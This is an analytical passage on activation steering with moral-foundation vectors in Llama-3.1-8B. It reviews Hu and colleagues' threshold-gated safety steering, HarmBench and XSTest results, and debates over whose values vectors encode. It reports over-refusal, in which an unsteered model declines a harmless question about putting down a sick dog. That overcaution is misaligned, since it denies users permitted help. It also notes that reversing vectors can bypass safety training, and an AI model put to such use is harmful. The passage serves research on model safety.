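Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, used steering to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer. They started with 15,222 English and Chinese sentences, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote around words from dictionaries of moral terms. Each context has a virtuous and a vicious ending. At an animal shelter, for example, the narrator either volunteers to help or ignores the animals.

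A probe that sorted the English sentences into ten classes, one virtue and one vice for each foundation, was right 65.6% of the time at layer 17, compared with 10% for guessing. Probes trained in one language partly worked in the other. Probes for care transferred much better from Chinese to English than the reverse. The researchers attribute this to a broader Chinese concept of benevolence. The Chinese dataset was also more than twice as large, which may have helped, but size can't be the whole explanation because some other classes transferred better from English to Chinese.

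The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state for vice from the average for virtue and used the difference to steer the model as it continued new stories. The table gives the percentage of continuations that GPT-5 classified as virtuous.

| Foundation | Steered towards vice | No steering | Steered towards virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
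| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |

The vectors clearly affect the stories, although for loyalty the strongest steering towards virtue barely helped. But the model was inventing a character's actions, not judging them. The vectors may also partly capture pleasantness, as in the early work on a moral direction. For example, when steered towards vice on sanctity, the model wrote that a historic temple stank. Vectors built from pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food or weather would be a useful comparison.

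### Harmful requests and needless refusals

For safety, Hu and colleagues applied the vectors only when the probe detected vice. For each foundation, the strength was

strength = max(0, probability of vice − 0.2) × base strength

If the probability is 0.7 and the base strength is 2, the strength is 1. If the probability is 0.15, the model runs unchanged. The researchers then multiplied the vector for each of the five foundations by its own strength and added the results.

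With this method, harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded 19.66% of the time, and the model wrongly refused 2.00% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Both rates were lower than without steering. For example, the unsteered model refused to say where someone could have a sick dog put down, while the steered model suggested a vet. The steered model also declined to help disguise code for a cyberattack, a request the unsteered model had fulfilled.

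Making a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too, so improving on both is a notable result. The improvement depends on the threshold, since both error rates were lowest at 0.2 and rose when the researchers moved it in either direction. They compared thresholds on these same two benchmarks, so a fresh set of requests would be a fairer test. They report no test of general ability, so the effect on other skills is unknown.

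### Control over an answer and the right answer

The best argument for steering models is that it may act on moral representations that prompts and training leave untouched. Hu and colleagues argue that standard safety training often works as an external guardrail and leaves a model's internal moral representations largely unchanged. Some of Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for authority and loyalty had little effect on the questionnaire, but sparse-autoencoder features for the same foundations had a clear effect. Training seems to have left these representations in place but made them harder to reach. Steering is also easy to adjust or switch off, unlike retraining.

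However, successful steering shows only that researchers can move an answer in a chosen direction, not that the new answer is better. Xu and colleagues, for instance, changed models' answers to ethical questions without making them more accurate. Hu and colleagues can also push the model towards vice by reversing the sign of their vectors, and they acknowledge that someone could use this to get around safety training.

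The choice of examples also settles disputed moral questions. The Chinese sentences in *The Straight and Narrow* include launching a demonstration as a vice because it defies authority. A vector built from many such examples could make a model rate protest as wrong. Moral foundations can conflict even when the examples are uncontroversial. Hu and colleagues describe a son who kills the man who stole his mother's savings. His act may count as both loyal and harmful, so someone has to decide how much weight to give loyalty and harm.

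The choice of moral foundation can also have political effects. When Yu and colleagues steered from authority towards care, all three base Qwen2.5 models gave slightly more liberal descriptions of their politics. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci) presents a method for steering a model towards a desired ethical framework while preserving its general competence, but the method can't determine which framework is right. The same issue arises with *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which identifies separate directions for a model's style of moral reasoning and for its verdict. Steering along the first changes how the model behaves when rules and consequences conflict.

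This objection also applies to prompts and training, which involve the same choices. But anyone who can see a prompt can read its instructions, whereas people have to test a steering vector of 4,096 numbers to learn which moral values it promotes. The case for steering is therefore strongest where people already agree on the goal, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, and much weaker where they disagree about the right verdict.

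Making verdicts more consistent may be a useful middle case. A model should judge two versions of a story alike if they contain the same relevant facts, and researchers can check this without first agreeing on the verdict. Removing the directions that Konrad and colleagues identified in Gemma might improve consistency, but researchers would first need to show that the removal works on new stories and leaves the model sensitive to facts that should change its judgment.
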